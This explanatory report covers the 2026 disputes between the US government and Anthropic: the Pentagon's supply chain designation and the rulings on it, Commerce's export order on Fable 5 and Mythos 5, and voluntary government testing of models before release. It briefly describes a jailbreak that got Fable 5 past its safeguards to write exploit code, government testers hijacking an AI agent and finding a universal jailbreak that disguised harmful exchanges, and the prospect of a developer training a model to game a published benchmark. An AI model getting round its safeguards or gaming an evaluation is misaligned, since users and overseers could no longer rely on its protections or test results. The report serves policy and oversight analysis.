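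An order to retrain Claude so that it refused fewer requests would have been harder to defend. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model with different training is arguably a different product. There is a partial precedent from 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it did not normally sell. But GM was already preparing to make them, so the order did not test whether the Act could force a company to create something it objected to. Another part of the Act helps create new production capacity, but mainly through purchases, loans and other financial support.

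No court has decided any of this for an AI model, because Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead. Congress's 2018 renewal of the priority power ran until September 30, 2025, so the threat needed a later extension to have legal force, and any new order would need one too.

### The measures of February 27 and March 3

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

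A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

The department prepared the paperwork afterwards, starting on Monday, March 2, when Michael wrote a four-page memorandum explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

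Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could cut its defense-related revenue by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### What rival developers accepted

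Hegseth's bargaining position depended on having other suppliers. His January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and he told Anthropic that its competitors had not raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban.

Lin's order contains little about that deal's terms. It cites a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on was "safety theater." The memo suggests that OpenAI accepted broad use but kept some technical protection, though Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Hegseth's remark is also weak evidence of what each developer signed, because he made it to pressure Anthropic.

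Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### The government's case

The government's main argument is about who should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question the secretary of war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, while fifteen supported Anthropic.

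The government also has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick any AI vendor, and her orders never required it to use Claude. But other contractors build Claude into what they sell the military, so the Pentagon said it needed a formal exclusion to keep Claude from coming back through a subcontractor. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum.

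AFPI also argues that a supplier can create a risk without intending sabotage. If it can withhold or alter a technology that troops rely on, or attach conditions to its use, an operation may fail. AI makes this worse because nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches its answers. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might build its moral views into a future version of Claude without saying so, and that testing might not reveal the change.

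During a military operation, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude. Michael cited this incident as part of his evidence that the company could not be trusted. Before the Pentagon took any of the measures, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The accountability argument is a persuasive reason not to buy Claude, because a democracy has good grounds for refusing to let a contractor decide which lawful missions its army may carry out. But the argument does not explain why agencies with no military role had to drop Claude, or why defense contractors had to stop using it for unrelated work.

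### Lin's ruling

Lin had already blocked the measures on March 26, about two weeks after Anthropic sued. Her final ruling of August 27 covered the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a law Congress passed to protect national security computer systems from sabotage.

#### The missing back door

Michael had written in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." He called the model a black box that might contain back doors. This reversed the roles of the encryption disputes, in which companies had accused the government of wanting back doors.

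Anthropic answered in sworn statements that once it delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see the prompts. It also said that it cannot update a deployed model the way software companies update a program. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

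The government offered no evidence against this, and its account of the risk changed. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern." They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other developer's black-box model.

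The remaining claim was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. Lin found no concrete reason to think the company would secretly tamper with its models. She noted that the White House had since discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Those discussions took place in April, two months before the Commerce Secretary's directive restricted access to a version of the model.

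#### Retaliation

In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit panel had treated encryption code itself as speech. Anthropic's claim rested on its public statements about the military's use of AI, so Lin did not have to decide whether an AI model is speech. Once a plaintiff shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a punishment, the government has to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment without that speech.

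Lin drew much of the evidence of motive from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin's ruling is easiest to attack on this point, because Hegseth had threatened the designation on February 24 over a contract term and implied that signing would prevent it. Lin answered that the government now claimed to fear secret tampering whatever the contract said, which would mean that signing could not have helped. Her answer exposes an inconsistency in the government's case, but it relies on what lawyers argued months later rather than on what Hegseth told Anthropic at the time.

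Her finding is stronger for the broader measures. A refused contract term may explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it can't easily explain why the housing finance regulator did. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors.

#### The statute and the procedure

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in negotiations. She thought that if a supplier could become an adversary by being stubborn over a contract, the law would hardly restrict the secretary.

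Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a statement that none was available. Department rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk the company posed, but Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

Lin held that the government violated the Constitution by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier, in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Under that decision, the government normally has to give a company notice and let it answer the unclassified evidence before applying that label. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about back doors before it became a reason for the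 designation.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers and siding with several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had also excluded Claude under a second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under this Act has 60 days to challenge the decision directly in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to litigate in two courts at once.

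The second law, Section 4713, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person," not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. This wording made it easier for the government to argue that it did not have to show Anthropic was an adversary.

On April 8, the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war. In early June, the Pentagon reviewed the designation and kept it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

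The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude was a risk the law covered, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He and Rao also rejected the retaliation claim.

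At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao both emphasized how unpredictable the models are. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

Their worry is reasonable, but it applies more to the model's training than to the two contract clauses that started the dispute. A usage policy cannot shut anything down. A model trained to be cautious can refuse an instruction, as the CDC found, but so can a competitor's model. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to test every model thoroughly before relying on it, not just Anthropic's. The clauses create a different but real risk that a commander might hesitate or lose time because a contract forbids the use, and that risk is the better defense of the ruling.

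#### Judge Henderson

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic fit the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error, because that argument would support the majority. At the May hearing, she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" despite Michael's best efforts, and that the designation looked like "a spectacular overreach," as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

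#### The rulings side by side

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | The section 3252 designation, the president's ban and the order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Record | The Pentagon's file, sworn statements and Michael's March 4 email | The Pentagon's stated reasons, largely from Michael's memorandum |
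| Main reasoning | No sign of planned sabotage; Anthropic's speech was a motive | A supplier's limits could make operations fail; weighing that risk is the secretary's job |
| Retaliation | Proved | Rejected |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the government, 2 to 1 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the courts reviewed different measures under different statutes. Both judgments can take effect together, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain but may not forbid its contractors to use Claude for unrelated work. The conflict over retaliation is harder to explain, because both courts were judging the motives of the same officials in the same week.

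### The appeals

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. When Lin issued her final ruling in August, she refused the government's request to delay her new injunction for a week, because the government had already obeyed the earlier one for five months.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's lawyers argue that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. They also argue that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision.

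The first argument matters to companies outside AI. Many suppliers limit how customers may use their products, and any limit could inconvenience the military. If such a limit is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the secretary could threaten almost any contractor that insisted on its terms. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority could answer that the secretary must still give reasons a court can review, although the April order shows how much judges may defer to those reasons in wartime.

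Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision on the petition when he wrote.

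## Export controls applied to AI models

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Claude because Anthropic put too many limits on its use. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, apparently because officials thought the limits on one of them were too weak. Commerce acted under the same body of regulations that has covered commercial encryption since 1996. Commerce had written controls for AI models once before, in January 2025, but never enforced them.

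### The 2025 rule on weights

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of some AI models. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). That many operations would take about two months on 20,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second.

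Companies would have needed a license to send these weights to a broad set of countries. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. But companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have sent weights without a license to any country not under an arms embargo.

Open-weight models were exempt. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule did not restrict the publication of their weights "in any way." The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold. Each improvement in open models would therefore have freed more closed models from control. This was a change from 1996, when Commerce refused to treat the availability of comparable products abroad as a reason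 to ease controls on encryption. The exemption for open-weight models left an odd gap, because a company could escape the rule by publishing its model's weights.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised to repeal it formally later. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement, which suggests that the bureau had not formally repealed the rule.

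### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a license before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably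 check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that it understood their concern to be a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got past some of the safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

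The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this claim and Anthropic's account, which was that a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

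### The return of the models, and what Anthropic promised

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) was the first to report the letter. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A third letter lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

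| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for any foreign person | License needed for any foreign person | Both models off for everyone |
| June 26 | No license for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's | No change | Mythos 5 returns to approved US organizations |
| June 30 | License requirement lifted | License requirement lifted | Fable 5 returns worldwide on July 1 |

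The formal control was no longer in place after June 30, but Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other organizations, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

Lutnick's last letter listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) goes further. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promises:

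- early government access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside the testers;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and early copies of its reports on misuse;
- dedicated staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which Fable 5 passes to an older model. Some customers complained that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

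This resembles the deal Commerce offered encryption companies in 1997, when it let companies with a plan for key recovery export 56-bit products. In both cases the state restricted sales, then eased the restriction in return for better access. It is uncertain how much Anthropic conceded, because its list mixes new proposals with work it had been doing with federal testers for nearly two years. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change." Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no appeal.

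### Whether using a hosted model is an export

As with encryption in the 1990s, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule makes sense for a blueprint, because an engineer who has studied one can take the knowledge home.

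The term "foreign person" excludes U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents, even those born abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, wrote that the order would lock most engineers at American labs out of their own models, citing labs where up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many of those staff are presumably citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein writes, more carefully, that the order could exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

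Whether a deemed export has taken place depends on what the foreign person receives. The rule fits fairly well for an Anthropic employee who handles the weights, because that person has the technology itself. A customer receives only answers to requests, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release." Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count, because nothing has been revealed. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

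Commerce's own past advice was an obstacle to restricting customers abroad. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department issued opinions that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, so legislators evidently thought Commerce needed a new law to control it.

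The first of the government's two plausible replies relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling access gives away more than a single answer suggests. This is a reason to watch for customers who send millions of requests, but it hardly makes one person's use an export.

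Rozenshtein offers a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. The provider clearly releases its answers. But this argument would support controlling particular answers, and Lutnick's letter controlled the models without naming any weapon or other item that their answers would help build.

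The letter cited two legal grounds. The first lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That explains the concern about cyberattacks, but not why the order covered Canadian or Japanese users. The second lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is broad enough to cover those users, but two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public-notice process they said the statute requires.

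On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the court had ruled. The government had also changed its restrictions on Bernstein's encryption code while their legality was still in dispute.

### The security case

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and the company had made it available to a very large number of people. If those safeguards failed broadly, anyone with a subscription could have had an expert attacker's abilities. Anthropic also accepted that no safeguards are perfect, and that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opens a wide range of harmful uses.

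Officials who believed this might be happening had good reason to act within days. A normal regulation takes far longer to issue, but a company can switch off a hosted model in an evening. Anthropic agreed in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

The evidence in this case looks weak. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight, including its small and much less capable Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. These were the company's own tests, but the government has published nothing to contradict them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the number later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

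Defenders of the order can reply that the danger was what the next jailbreak might expose. The two sides disagree about whether a narrow failure three days after release predicts a broad one. Anthropic thought it did not, because it had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests, and a minor jailbreak would unlock only those.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but without a published assessment, nobody outside the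 government can tell whether CAISI found one.

### Objections to the process and the reach

Commerce imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, which it uses to notify one company privately that it needs a license. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one covered every foreigner in the world, whereas such letters normally concern particular customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

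A secret letter is useful when publicity would warn a smuggler or reveal a weakness to attackers, but it was a poor way to regulate a product already on general sale. Customers lost the service without notice, and other developers could not tell what would lead to their receiving a similar letter. Kessler confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

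Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for Americans too, and used export law because they had no power to order that directly. One piece of evidence is an unnamed official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses. A ban on foreign users would also have been a strange remedy for a jailbreak, since American criminals could use it just as well.

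If Transformer is right, Commerce used a power over foreign trade to license a domestic product, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licenses for AI. That disclaimer looks even weaker given Kessler's testimony that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

Some critics suspected that the order was another move in the administration's feud with Anthropic. Hegseth strengthened that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. But OpenAI also limited the release of its next model that month at the government's request, so the evidence for a purely personal motive is mixed.

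### Reactions abroad and their limits

The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that borders would not affect access to it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser say these events were not coincidental.

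They are probably right about the advertising, but they can't be right about the models, because nobody trains and tests a competitive model overnight. These developers already had the products, and the order gave them a sales argument.

Foreign commentators drew a similar lesson. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, wrote that businesses around the world had lost a model they had built their work on. RUSI reports that British companies, including BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission presented a package on technological independence. Governments were already moving in this direction before June. Christakis, a French law professor, rejects the idea in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington deliberately aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, and thinks the order may have reflected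 a legitimate security concern.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the 18-day order, and OpenRouter's customers choose between models far more freely than a bank tied to one supplier. The figures show that foreign buyers have alternatives, but researchers would need data on canceled contracts or sales by country, from before and after June, to show that anyone left Anthropic because of the order.

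William Reinsch ran export controls at the Commerce Department when the encryption rules changed. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he sees a familiar pattern, in which strict American controls on technologies such as encryption, satellites and semiconductors encouraged foreign substitutes. He does not conclude that the government should stop controlling exports, because loose controls let dangerous products reach capable rivals. He also expects any technical fix to fail eventually. His advice is to "run faster," which is sensible but would not have helped an official decide what to do about Fable 5 on June 12.

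### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to giving foreigners access to one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Commerce had made roughly the same distinction in its old opinions, between handing over the technology and selling the use of it, but Lutnick ignored it in his order.

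The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which implies that a Chinese developer might need some form of permission before publishing a new model's weights. The 2025 American rule would not have required permission. The licensing provision could matter more to foreigners than the rest of the list, because many rely on downloadable Chinese models. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse.

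Companies could read the Chinese proposal before it became final, whereas Anthropic learned of the restrictions it faced as they took effect. But until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance any exports of the technologies listed in the draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

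## Government testing before release, and government copies of models

Anthropic promised the government early access to its future models to get its existing ones back on the market in June. By then, federal officials had been testing unreleased models for almost two years. No general law requires companies to allow this testing; they allow it by agreement. Since the summer of 2026, a second voluntary program has run alongside those agreements, on terms the White House will not publish.

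### What "access" can mean

A government tester may send a model requests, as a customer does. This shows how the product behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The company may instead supply a version with the filters switched off, or one it has trained to refuse nothing. Testing such a version better shows what a criminal could do after a successful jailbreak, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. A government that holds the weights needs much less from the company. It can run the model on its own machines and, with enough skill, retrain it to stop refusing.

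| Form of access | What the government gets | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Evidence of how the product and its safeguards behave | Watch requests, unless it has agreed not to, and cut off access |
| Testing without safeguards | Evidence of the model's full abilities, and temporary use of them | Cut off access, if it hosts the model |
| Holding the weights | A working copy that runs without the company | Enforce its contract and withhold the next version |

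News reports often call all three "access," although the second gives an intelligence agency a powerful tool for a few weeks and the third may give it one permanently. The parts of the NSA that lost Mythos 5 in June had been using it as a service. A copy on the agency's own computers would have kept working, though its staff would still have had to obey the White House.

### The testing agreements

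President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two voluntary agreements, under which a new institute within NIST would get access to their major models before and after release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the agreements continued. His administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later tested Fable 5's safeguards but has no power to stop a release. More large technology companies signed agreements on May 5, 2026.

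The companies have supplied some of the best public evidence that the testing is useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and about half their attempts succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers had used early access to learn how the product worked, but they found the flaws in the released version, which is a good argument for letting them continue testing after launch.

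Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had given American and British government testers several versions of its systems, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's filters by disguising harmful exchanges, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. Companies choose which cases to publish, so the published cases show that government testers can find serious problems but not how often they do.

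A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 tasks. Testers who gave it *n* typical tasks would see at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

*n* has to be about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. A service that handled 100 million tasks a day would produce about a thousand of them in that day. Skilled testers can find failures in fewer tests because they look for weak points, but attackers also look for weak points and have more time.

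### What the June order says

President Trump's order of June 2 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a separate process. They were to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' abilities in cyberattacks and cyber defense, and to set a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models."

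According to the White House text, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and then help officials choose those partners. Under a related provision, CISA is to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

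Only cyber abilities count toward the threshold, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens would not be covered. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves, although press accounts sometimes describe the 30 days as a limit on how long the public waits.

The order does not define "access," so it could mean querying a model, testing it without safeguards or conceivably holding the weights. It says access should be subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and to requirements on "use." Those requirements could stop the NSA from taking a model it is supposed to be testing and using it in an operation, but whether they do depends on the unpublished framework.

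The order also states that one of its sections does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," but another section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The June 12 directive, issued under export law ten days after the order, was therefore consistent with the order's wording. A company could not have enforced the denial in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

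*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the program voluntary in form but notes that it creates many lasting mechanisms, including the benchmark and the review window. The NSA's role in deciding which models need review was new, but the briefing overlooks CAISI when it calls the program the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating models before release.

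### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

The first big test of the program came in late June, before the program existed. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access one customer at a time. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives this account and says that OpenAI was forced to limit the release.

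"Forced" may be too strong, because OpenAI had its own reasons to agree. A gradual release gives defenders time to repair their software, and the government is a valuable customer. But officials went beyond what the order describes. The order has developers and the government choose partners together, which doesn't necessarily mean that an official approves each customer. The framework meant to set out the procedure was also more than a month from completion.

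A company in a voluntary program should be able to decline and release its model without penalty. OpenAI complied in the case of GPT-5.6, so that case doesn't show whether it could have declined. Its executives had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's two newest models off the market. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the program amounts to "soft compliance." In her view, a company can't refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

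Her account fits the known facts better than the official description does, although a single company refusing without consequences would prove her wrong. No such case is public, and VandeHei's report that the administration rejected unnamed models supports her account.

When a company consents to government restrictions, outsiders also have little to challenge. Commerce restricted Fable 5 through a written order that cited particular regulations, so a customer could sue over it. A business that officials kept off the GPT-5.6 list would have had trouble finding a decision to appeal, because OpenAI could say it had chosen its customers itself.

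### The framework nobody may read

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was finished. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a date for companies to start using it. Although the benchmark and the threshold are classified, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is not, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

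The next day more than a dozen companies met the Office of the National Cyber Director to go over it. Participants were reportedly still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the work may not have been finished. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared responsibility for it with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. Just before the meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House how it would assess models, and complained that companies were getting changing instructions instead of clear rules.

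The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A developer could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, and an attacker might use the results to choose which model to steal. These reasons hardly apply to a description of who submits what, when and to whom, and the government evidently agrees, since it has not classified that description.

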